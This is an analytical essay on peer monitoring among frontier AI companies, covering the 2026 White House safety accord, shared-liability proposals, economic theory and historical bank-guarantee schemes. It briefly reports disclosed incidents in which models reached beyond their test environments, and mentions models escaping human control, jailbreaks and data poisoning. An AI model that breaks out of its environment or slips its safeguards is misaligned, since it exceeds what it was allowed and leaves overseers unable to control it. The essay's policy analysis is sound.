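# Peer monitoring among companies that share an AI safety standard: when it works

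## What peer monitoring is and what AI companies have agreed to

Peer monitoring is an arrangement in which companies that have accepted the same standard check one another's compliance, either directly or through a body they run together. Several industries have long experience with it. Nuclear operators send engineers to inspect each other's plants, and American accounting firms reviewed each other's audit work for many years. The question is whether frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, could do something similar for safety. For example, could Anthropic usefully check that Google runs the safety tests it has promised to run, and could Google do the same for Anthropic?

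Peer monitoring became topical on 29 September 2026, when six technology executives and President Donald Trump signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Under the accord, each company mostly polices its own work, though Trump told reporters afterwards that the companies would be policing each other. The two arrangements have different weaknesses.

### Who does the checking

In self-assessment, a company's own safety team tests whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and the company's managers decide whether the results are good enough to release the model. The safety team knows the model at least as well as anyone else does, but it works for people who want to sell the model.

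A third-party audit is an assessment by a body that is neither the company nor a competitor, such as an evaluation firm the company pays to check whether its monitoring catches what it should. Some American states have started to legislate on such audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force*, pointed to safety audits in Illinois and new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

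In government inspection, a public official does the auditor's job, as when a nuclear regulator's inspector checks a power station. The United States has only a mild version of this for AI. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government their most powerful models to test up to 30 days before release. Companies may decline, and the order states that it creates no power to require a licence.

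In peer monitoring, competitors check each other's work. OpenAI's engineers might go through Meta's test records, for instance. A rival's staff have the expertise to notice a skipped test, since they work under the same pressure to skip it. But their employer might profit from what they find, or might not want anyone to look closely at an industry practice it shares.

Peer monitoring takes three forms. One is peer review, in which staff from other member companies make a scheduled visit to a member, read its records, interview its people and write a report. Another is outside testing, in which a company probes a rival's released model much as any customer could. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a cooperative version of this on each other's models in 2025. Outside testing needs far less access than peer review and shows how a model behaves, but it reveals little about how the company trained or guarded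 the model.

Joint liability makes members pay some or all of what a failed member owes. It doesn't prescribe inspections, so members choose how to monitor each other. Suppose six companies accept such a rule, and one of them causes $10 billion of damage but can pay only $4 billion. (A company that cannot pay the full damages it is liable for is "judgment-proof".) If the other five split the rest equally, they owe $1.2 billion each. If watching the sixth company could have cut the chance of that accident by one percentage point, it would have been worth $12 million to each of them. They might hire inspectors, pay for outside tests, or make the sixth company slow down as a condition of staying in the group.

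It also creates a free-rider problem, because each of the five companies would rather the other four paid for the monitoring. It creates moral hazard too, because a company may take more risk if it knows others will cover $6 billion of its losses.

### The White House accord

The document's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title refers to today's frontier models as well as hypothetical future ones. The executives who signed were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which, as AP noted, is now part of SpaceX.

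Much of the text came from the industry. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico, Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and circulated a draft before the signing. Huang gathered support among the other guests, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the wording.

Nearly two dozen executives attended the White House lunch where the signing took place, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), so most left without signing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* listed Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir among those who did not sign. The absence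 of AMD and Palantir probably matters little, since neither is known for training frontier models. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more, because both build large models and run data centres on which other developers depend. No Chinese developer signed either. Peer monitoring reaches only companies that have accepted the standard, so even a perfect scheme among these six would leave out serious competitors.

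Each signatory agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Infosecurity Magazine listed. The accord gave no dates for them. Some dates followed on 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met representatives of the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quoted the White House statement that followed the meeting.

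| Layer | What the company agrees to do | Who does the checking | Date agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | The company's own staff | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
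| Internal team | Verify that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | The company's own staff | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | An outside body that the company hires | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the reports of staff and auditors and ensure that the company fixes the problems | Independent members of the company's own board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

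Companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" to meet the January date for the board committees. The White House statement also referred to monitoring in "critical areas", which nobody has yet defined, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

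The accord has no legal force, and it sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores the agreement altogether. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories left open the possibility that the four steps might one day become law. Some of its content was not new. Eastland noted that several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluation. But six competitors have now signed the same list, so outsiders and the other signatories at least have something to hold each company to.

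### "Policing each other"

Trump's claim went further than the document. The source for it is Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, a report for Axios published on the afternoon of the signing. If something goes wrong, Trump told reporters, "their companies are at stake ... They're really going to be policing each other." (The ellipsis is Axios's.)

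This claim about incentives conflates two risks to a company. Its own model may do damage, which gives it a reason to monitor itself. A rival's model may also do damage and turn customers, courts or legislators against the whole industry. Only the second risk gives the company a reason to monitor the rival, and it must weigh that risk against the customers it might win if the rival is disgraced.

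None of the four layers has one signatory inspect another. Two rely on the company's own staff, one on its directors and one on a hired outsider. A competitor might conceivably offer to be the "evaluator", but it would struggle to pass as independent. The auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board, and the four layers give the other five signatories no right to see the report. AP recorded Trump also praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" that day, and that phrase describes the accord much better.

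Trump also suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". That would be oversight from above rather than companies monitoring one another.

In one clause of the accord, the signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety, and these meetings could develop into peer monitoring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the accord provides for no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies would have to agree on such things at the meetings. They could also agree there to compare audit results or to send reviewers to each other's offices, but they have not promised to do so. Amodei told reporters on the day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

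### What the companies have in common

A shared standard is a set of safety duties that several companies have accepted in the same or equivalent terms. The accord barely qualifies. It requires all six companies to have "robust" controls but contains no measure of robustness, and its January deadline is for minimum internal standards, which suggests that each company will write its own. Several already have a safety framework (a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards), and these frameworks differ. A rival could check whether Meta has hired an auditor, but would find it much harder to check whether Meta's controls are robust enough, because the six companies have not agreed on what that means.

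The companies can also talk to each other through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023 to reduce the risks of advanced AI and support industry standards, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported. Of these four founders, only Microsoft did not sign the accord. In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from) as examples of the flaws that members report. The Forum's later *Progress Update* adds that members also share information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced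 cyber threats.

This work is useful and has accustomed competitors to sharing sensitive safety information, but it is still some way from peer monitoring. A member that reports a new jailbreak is warning the others about an attacker. The agreement is voluntary, and the categories of information it lists do not include whether members have kept their own safety promises. Faisal reported that the government's task force will communicate with the six companies through the Forum, which may give it a larger role. That would make the Forum a natural choice to run a monitoring scheme if the companies wanted one, but relaying messages to the government would not give it the power to inspect anyone.

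Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each company was reporting on its own models, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a competitor would have found the problem. They do help to explain why all six companies might fear the same new laws. Eastland cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails.

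### The parts of a working scheme

For one company to check another, and for the check to change anything, several things have to be in place:

- The company needs a stake in its rival's conduct. Shared stakes are losses that fall on a company because another member failed, whether through liability, reputation, regulation or insurance. Where these are small, looking away is cheaper than looking. Joint liability is one way to make them larger on purpose.
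- It needs a view of that conduct. Observability is how far others can see and check a company's compliance. A released model is fairly easy to examine, while a training run inside a rival's data centre is not.
- The reviewers must be competent and honest. Competitors have the competence. Honesty is harder, because reviewers who know that their own turn will come may go easy on one another, a habit that goes by the name of lenient reciprocity here.
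- A breach must have consequences. The group has to be able to do something to the offender that hurts more than compliance would have.
- The law must leave room for all this. Rivals who meet to set standards and exchange confidential information can run into competition law and trade-secret law. Crowell & Moring warned that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.
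- Someone above the group may have to step in when the members protect each other. That could be a government regulator or a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, with or without government supervision. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a candidate for such a role.

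## Shared stakes: when a company gains by watching a rival

A company that inspects a rival spends its own money and staff time. It gets something back only if an accident at the rival would have hurt it, and only if the inspection makes that accident less likely. So it has a reason to monitor when:

(fall in the probability of an accident) × (its share of the loss − what it gains when the rival stumbles) > cost of monitoring

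The loss here means the watching company's shared stakes, as defined above. It includes harm to the public only to the extent that courts, legislators or customers pass that harm on to that company.

### One accident, three industries

Suppose an accident at one AI company would cost the five other companies in the industry $100 billion, split equally. Monitoring that company costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. (These figures are invented.) Each of the five stands to lose $20 billion, so the monitoring is worth $20 million to each. Any one of them could pay for all of it and still come out $10 million ahead.

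With nineteen other companies, each stands to lose only about $5.3 billion. Monitoring is then worth about $5.3 million to each, so none will pay $10 million for it alone. The same is true with five companies if each would win $12 billion of business from the disgraced rival, because that reduces the net loss to each to $8 billion and the value of monitoring to $8 million.

| Other companies | Loss to each | Business each wins | Value of monitoring to each | Value to all of them together |
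|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 billion | None | $20 million | $100 million |
| 19 | $5.3 billion | None | $5.3 million | $100 million |
| 5 | $20 billion | $12 billion | $8 million | $40 million |

In every row, the companies would benefit from paying the $10 million jointly. In the last row, for example, each would put in $2 million and get $8 million of protection. This is the basic argument for a common body that collects dues and does the monitoring for everyone.

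Free riding makes even the first row less safe than it looks. When one inspection is enough for everyone, game theorists call the problem a volunteer's dilemma. In the standard solution, the companies decide separately and each is as well off waiting as monitoring. Each then has about a 16% chance of monitoring, and there is a 42% chance that nobody does. A rota would solve the problem if the companies talk to each other and keep to it.

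Competitors won't share a rival's lost business evenly either. Most of it will probably go to the closest competitor, which sells a similar product and understands the rival's technology best. The company most able to spot a skipped test may therefore have the least reason to look for one.

The result also depends heavily on how much monitoring lowers the risk, which nobody has measured for AI. If monitoring cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would be worth $2 million to each of the five companies, and none would monitor. If the rival can hide its breaches or ignore complaints about them, monitoring doesn't lower the risk at all and isn't worthwhile, however large a company's stake.

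### What economists learned from village lending

Much of the economic theory of peer monitoring comes from the study of very small loans. In *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, Stiglitz (1990) sought to explain the success of the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent about $70 at a time to farmers in self-selected groups of roughly five. Members were responsible for one another's repayments, and none could borrow again until the group had cleared its existing loans.

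In Stiglitz's model, a bank can't see whether a borrower puts the money into a safe project or a gamble. The gamble pays the borrower more if it succeeds, but if it fails, the borrower goes bankrupt and the bank takes the loss. The bank protects itself by keeping loans small, since larger loans make gambling more tempting. Stiglitz then adds a neighbour who cosigns the loan and pays part of it if the borrower defaults. Competition forces the bank to pass the gain from these payments on to borrowers as a lower interest rate.

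Suppose the safe project succeeds 90% of the time and the gamble 60%, and a solvent cosigner must pay 10% of a defaulted loan. If two neighbours cosign for each other and both play safe, a neighbour who succeeds has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, which costs 1% of the loan on average. The interest rate falls by one percentage point, which offsets that cost. If both gamble, the average cost rises to 4% of the loan for the same discount. This makes gambling less attractive, so the bank can safely lend more. Stiglitz proves that when the cosigner's share is small, the benefit of the larger loan outweighs the neighbours' extra risk.

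Stiglitz assumes that the neighbours decide together whether to gamble and that, if they do, they agree not to report it. Cosigning works because it changes what the pair wants to do. Similarly, if two AI companies both profit from skipping an expensive test, a right to inspect each other may achieve nothing, because they can both skip it and keep quiet. Their shared losses have to be large enough that they would both rather run the test.

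Other features of village life don't carry over well to AI companies. Stiglitz treats information about a neighbour as practically free because people learn it by living nearby, while an AI company would have to pay engineers to examine a rival's work. He also warns that members of large groups leave others to do the monitoring and to face the ill will that comes from reporting an offender. That ill will could be expensive in AI, so a developer that rents computing power from Amazon might hesitate to accuse Amazon of cutting corners.

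Stiglitz also expects the most reliable farmers to group together, leaving the least reliable with one another. This grouping protects a careful farmer, who is liable only for the group's debts. It would protect a careful AI company much less, because legislators who react to an accident at a company outside the group can still write rules for everyone.

Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, asked which kind of monitor is most useful to whoever sets the terms of a scheme: one who makes good behaviour a dollar cheaper or one who makes bad behaviour a dollar more expensive. Both strengthen the incentive to behave well, but only the first also makes people more willing to take part. This matters for a voluntary accord that any signatory can leave. An OpenAI engineer who helps Meta build a better biosecurity test may do more for the scheme than one who only threatens to expose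 Meta's current test, though threats may still be worth making if they take far fewer resources.

Varian also showed why a group might admit a bad member. In his example, a bank interviews one member of each group and lends to everyone or no one based on that interview. A bad borrower, whose project will return nothing, can offer the loan money to the other members as a bribe. They refuse only if their own projects would at least double their money, because otherwise the bribe is worth the risk of a failed interview. The bribe is less tempting if the bank lends to members in turn and makes later loans only if earlier projects succeed. For an existing group of four, the return per dollar at which members refuse the bribe then falls from $2 to about $1.33. Among AI companies, the "bribe" could be lobbying weight or a large contract. Existing members would keep careless companies out only if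 membership were valuable and they could lose it when a newcomer failed.

Sharing losses can also backfire. In *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991), Stiglitz and Richard Arnott studied people who have ordinary insurance and also promise to help family and friends after a loss. The extra help is beneficial if the friends can observe each other's efforts perfectly, but if they know no more about each other's carefulness than the insurer does, it crowds out market insurance and does harm. So a promise by six AI companies to cover one another's damages would be dangerous unless they could see each other's safety work better than an outside insurer could.

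Another strand of theory covers teams, whose members share a result that depends on everyone's effort. Marx and Squintani (2009) found that a manager can sometimes get high effort by assigning team members to monitor one another, without penalising those who fail to monitor as long as the team's output is high. This finding is probably a poor guide for AI, because the "output" of a safety scheme is the absence of disasters, and several years could pass without one even if nobody checked anything. A scheme aimed at rare accidents needs a way to find out whether the monitoring took place.

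### Does one company's accident hurt the others?

Unless companies accept joint liability, much of their shared stake comes from reputation and from the regulation that follows a scandal. The best evidence on the size of that stake comes from the chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) tested whether an accident at one American chemical company lowered the share prices of the others.

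There are two reasons to expect one company's safety failure to hurt its rivals. Outsiders often can't tell a safe chemical plant from a dangerous one, so they judge the industry as a whole. Governments may also find it easier to penalise the whole industry. When the US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up.

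Barnett and King wanted to know how the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, had changed the stock market's reaction to ordinary accidents. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks between 1980 and 2000 and identified 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the shares of other companies, drawn from a sample of 735, departed from their expected value over the following five days.

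Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, it lowered them by about 1.1%. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, said companies had learned that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

These share-price figures reflect both sides of the calculation, because investors mark a company down for the stigma and regulation it may suffer and up for the customers it may win from the rival. In the chemical industry, the harm outweighed the gain on average. Barnett and King also cite older work by Jarrell and Peltzman on product recalls, which found that General Motors lost more value after a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did.

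In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion would lose roughly $3 billion at the pre-Bhopal rate and $11 billion at the post-Bhopal rate. If monitoring cut the risk of that loss by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth about $3 million before the crisis and $11 million after it. If monitoring cost $10 million, the company would start only after the industry had had a disaster.

I wouldn't lean on these percentages too heavily, and neither should an AI company's finance department.

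Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, and the average accident injured three or four employees, far less severe than the disasters that worry AI researchers.

Companies that share a reputation also have a reason to work on their public image directly. After the chemical industry introduced its self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, the spillover from one company's accident to others became negligible, although earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Barnett and King suggest that outreach and communication may explain why the spillover fell anyway. If plant tours and advertising can reduce the shared loss, they also reduce a company's reason to inspect its rivals. Companies outside the programme were protected as much as members, so joining brought little reputational reward.

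The same kind of test could show whether the AI incidents of 2026 hurt other AI companies. A researcher would check whether rivals' shares fell relative to the market when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The results would be hard to interpret because large AI companies constantly produce other significant news, and Barnett and King discarded 15 accidents that coincided with such news. Google and Meta also earn a great deal from advertising, which would dilute any effect on their shares.

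The White House accord placed the same four layers of control on all six signatories, whether or not they had disclosed an incident. That resembles the common fee on chemical producers, but it is weak evidence of a large shared loss, because the industry helped write the terms and the accord carries no penalties. Trump's prediction that the companies would police each other depends on their expecting much worse consequences after the next accident.

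### Safety rules that loosen when a rival slips

Several AI companies have meanwhile written an opposing incentive into their safety frameworks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly weighed the risk from their own models against that from models already available elsewhere.

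OpenAI's April 2025 version was among the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable. Meta rated a model's risk "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so an equally capable rival model could keep Meta's below that threshold.

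A sensible argument for such clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from one model, extra safeguards on a second may not make anyone safer. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. The argument is weaker for other risks. Bad health advice does more damage as more people receive it, and two models that each carry a 1% risk of escaping human control together carry about twice the risk of one.

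These clauses give a company a reason to examine its rivals, because it can't claim the exemption without evidence that a rival's safeguards are weak. They give it much less reason to get the weakness fixed. Suppose a company spends $10 million examining a rival and finds a serious gap. Getting the gap closed would save it $20 million in expected losses, as in the first example above. If it could instead save $50 million by dropping one of its own safeguards, it would do better to leave the gap open. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, which would at least make the gap public and might shame the rival into closing it.

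The company would also have a motive to judge the rival harshly. Williams and colleagues note that outsiders may miss a developer's confidential safeguards, and that companies tend to overrate their own measures. A mistaken finding that a rival's safeguards are weak could lead a second company to lower its standards, and a third to follow. They call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the baseline for everyone. They also describe a slower version, in which each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody tracks the total.

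Conditional promises can also deter breaches, though. A company tempted to cut a safeguard for a competitive advantage may hold back if it knows its rivals would quickly do the same and wipe out the advantage. For this to work, rivals have to notice the cut soon and respond only to real breaches.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic is the clearest example of how competitors' conduct can change a company's promises. Its earlier safety framework implied that it would pause development or deployment if it could not keep its models' risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported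 that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains the reasoning in more detail. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

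Anthropic's old promise was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that it already contained an escape clause for cases in which competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others fell short. It kept its existing safeguards, but for future ones it now starts from a lower standard and commits to a higher one mainly if others adopt it or if Anthropic has a clear lead. For instance, security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model used to be one of Anthropic's own commitments and is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund came to prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, but they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

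Under version 3.4, Anthropic's obligations depend partly on what it knows about its rivals. One obligation concerns competitors that have, or are about to have, a "highly capable" model, which is roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all of these competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction and delay its own models until it can. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay its models.

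A careful rival gains by making its safety work easy to verify, because Anthropic may have to accept similar burdens if the evidence is good. Anthropic has less incentive to examine its rivals. Its duty to delay applies only when it has strong evidence about all relevant competitors, so it could avoid the duty by not looking hard, and a single secretive or careless competitor would keep the duty from applying. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. The independent assessments promised in the White House accord could supply some of that information, but only if the companies agree to share them with one another.

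## Shared liability: the record in banking, insurance and lending, and the proposals for AI

When an AI company causes more damage than it can pay for, its victims bear the rest. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier companies pay it instead. This would give every company a large stake in its rivals' conduct, even without a scandal. Several American states tried something similar with banks before the Civil War, and their results are the best available test of whether companies that pay for each other's failures also monitor each other.

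### Friedman's proposal: rivals pay the rest of the bill

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a form of joint liability that starts only when the company at fault has run out of money, or when the damages pass some other threshold set in advance. Friedman argues that AI could contribute to disasters even worse than Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic, citing estimates that Katrina did $125 billion in damage and that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

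Each company would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI products. The precedent is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and charges banks according to financial and risk measures.

In the earlier example, five companies split an unpaid bill of $6 billion equally, at $1.2 billion each. If the formula instead gives the largest company 40% of the bill and the other four 15% each, the largest pays $2.4 billion and the others $0.9 billion each. Monitoring that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $24 million to the largest company, compared with $12 million under equal shares. If the monitoring costs $20 million, the largest company will pay for it alone, whereas under equal shares no company would.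 Unequal shares can therefore reduce free riding, but they leave most of the monitoring to one company.

The formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is, so a company's share wouldn't rise if it skipped a biosecurity test or fall if it hired fifty more safety researchers. A formula that counted audit results would reward care more directly, but it would also give every company a financial stake in its auditor's verdict.

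Friedman expects shared liability to lead companies to negotiate voluntary agreements. They might share alignment tools, which detect or constrain dangerous behaviour in a model. Such tools are easy to copy and hard to profit from, so companies have little commercial reason to develop them. Under shared liability, a company that gave a rival a good tool would lower its own expected liability. Companies might also agree on safety practices and third-party audits, and the law that created the liability could exempt these agreements from competition rules.

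AI companies might also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Many of the largest American law firms belong to mutuals, even though they compete for clients and could buy ordinary insurance. An AI mutual could offer basic cover to companies that met minimum safety standards and more cover to those that did more. Its value would lie in the conditions it set. Sharing liabilities wouldn't by itself reduce the total bill, since the same companies would be paying the premiums and the liabilities. But the mutual could charge a higher premium to a company that refused a test, or withdraw its cover, provided it could tell whether the company had run the test.

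### Would companies take more risks?

Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is an exhaustion threshold, which requires the company at fault to spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. That company therefore has as much to lose from an accident as it does under present law. Friedman models the scheme on state insurance guaranty funds, in which other insurers contribute only after a member has become insolvent.

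But bankruptcy might itself do harm. The failed company could be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous owner could acquire its staff and technology. Friedman therefore considers lower thresholds, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company can pay, or a decision by a public authority. Rivals would then pay for a company that was still in business, and that company would have less reason to be careful.

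To limit this, Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the company must repay, and restricting its access to government grants and legal protections. Repayment looks like the better safeguard, because a company that survives eventually bears the cost itself. Friedman also relies on the risk-based shares, but these affect only what a company pays for other companies' accidents, not what it pays for its own.

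Friedman adds that some moral hazard might be useful. At present the public pays when a company gambles and can't cover the damage. If rivals had to pay instead, they would have more reason to restrain the gambler. That is plausible as long as they have some way to do so. Friedman assumes they will find one, but gives no example of insurers in a guaranty fund inspecting each other. State regulators examine insurers' books, so a guaranty fund can operate for decades without any peer monitoring.

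The proposal also depends on courts holding the first company liable. Friedman acknowledges that if they rarely do, its rivals have little to fear. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers one remedy, a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The bill would complement shared liability well, since it would establish who owes the money and shared liability would make more of it collectable. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. Ramakrishnan argues that government or neutral experts need to investigate the risks before harm occurs.

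### Ball's proposal: losing legal protection together

Companies can also share a loss without paying each other's debts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private regulators, which would set safety standards and audit each participating company once a year. Companies could choose whether to take part and which regulator to use. In return for meeting the standards, a company would be protected from tort claims when a customer misused its model, for instance to commit fraud. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

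Companies share the loss because the commission can revoke the licence of a private regulator that behaves negligently, perhaps by ignoring breaches, and every company under that regulator then loses its protection. Ball imagines two developers, A and B, that both choose the most lenient regulator. B's poorly supervised models cause a major harm, the commission revokes the regulator's licence, and A can be sued as well. This risk should make A hesitate to choose a lax regulator.

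This gives A a reason to worry about B, but A's easiest response is to choose a stricter regulator. The plan requires private regulators to be independent of the industry, so A can't use a seat on the regulator to examine B's records. A could still complain to the regulator if it noticed something wrong. Ball's rule may well produce better regulators, but probably less peer monitoring than Friedman's.

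The stake is also narrower, because the protection covers only misuse by customers. If a company's own model escaped during internal use and started defrauding people, the company could be sued whether or not its regulator kept the licence. For that kind of accident, A would have little to lose from B's carelessness beyond any effect on their common regulator.

Shared liability can work poorly when a group is too large or too small. If all six signatories of the White House accord used the same regulator, the commission would have to expose six of the country's most influential companies to lawsuits over a failure at one. Officials might be reluctant to use this power, which Ball calls a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct. If the companies instead used many specialised regulators, very few would share the consequences of any one failure. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves.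 They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) makes this second criticism and suggests a minimum membership for each regulator.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to a similar idea, licensed verification organisations, arguing that nobody in the system pays when a verifier gets it wrong. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the claims. Ball's regulators would at least risk losing their licences, and therefore their business, but they would not owe the victims anything.

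### Banks that guaranteed each other

American banks in the early nineteenth century issued their own paper notes, which holders could exchange for gold or silver at the bank. When a bank failed, shopkeepers and workers could be left with notes worth much less than face value. Golembe and Warburton (1958), in *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States During the Period 1829-1866*, reconstructed the schemes that six states set up to protect holders of notes or deposits.

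New York's scheme, which began in 1829, collected small annual payments from banks into a fund. Vermont and Michigan copied it. In 1834, Indiana instead made its member banks responsible for each other's debts, without a fund. Ohio and Iowa later combined the two methods but relied mainly on the mutual guarantee. In Indiana, Ohio and Iowa, the members were called "branches" of a state bank, but each was an independent business with its own shareholders and profits.

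The results for New York, Indiana and Ohio come mainly from research by the economist Warren Weber, which Clement (2010) described for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *An Antebellum Lesson*.

| | New York (from 1829) | Indiana (from 1834) | Ohio (from 1845) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 91 | 13 | About 33 |
| Debts covered | All debts until 1842, then notes only | All debts | Notes only |
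| What a member could owe | 0.5% of its capital a year | About 20% of its capital for one average failure | About 5% of its capital for one average failure |
| Supervisors | Three commissioners | One director from each member, plus a president and four directors chosen by the legislature | One representative of each member, plus a president they chose from outside |
| Strongest power | Ask a court to stop a bank that was insolvent or had broken the law | Close a bank for mismanagement | Close a bank for disobeying an order |
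| Outcome | Fund ran out of money | No failures | Four failures; other members redeemed the notes in full |

A New York bank with $100,000 of capital owed the fund at most $500 a year, however many other banks failed. A similar bank in Indiana stood to lose around $20,000 from a single average failure. The Indiana bank therefore had far more reason to care whether other banks were reckless, and it also had a director on the board that could close them.

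Until 1843, New York's commissioners were supposed to visit every bank three times a year, while the rule in Indiana was twice a year and Ohio's board aimed for once. However, New York's commissioners could do much less with what they found. They could ask a court to act against a bank that was already insolvent or had broken the law, but they could not stop a solvent, law-abiding bank from taking foolish risks. They were also few, and they had no money at stake because they could not own bank shares.

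Indiana's board could act much earlier. The law required the board to suspend a bank that was "mismanaging its affairs" in a way that endangered the others. Short of suspension, the board could restrict dividends and cap loans anywhere between 1.25 and 2.5 times a bank's capital. Banks had to report their condition to the board every month. Ohio's board could order a bank to reduce its notes or other debts to a level the board considered safe, and close the bank if it refused.

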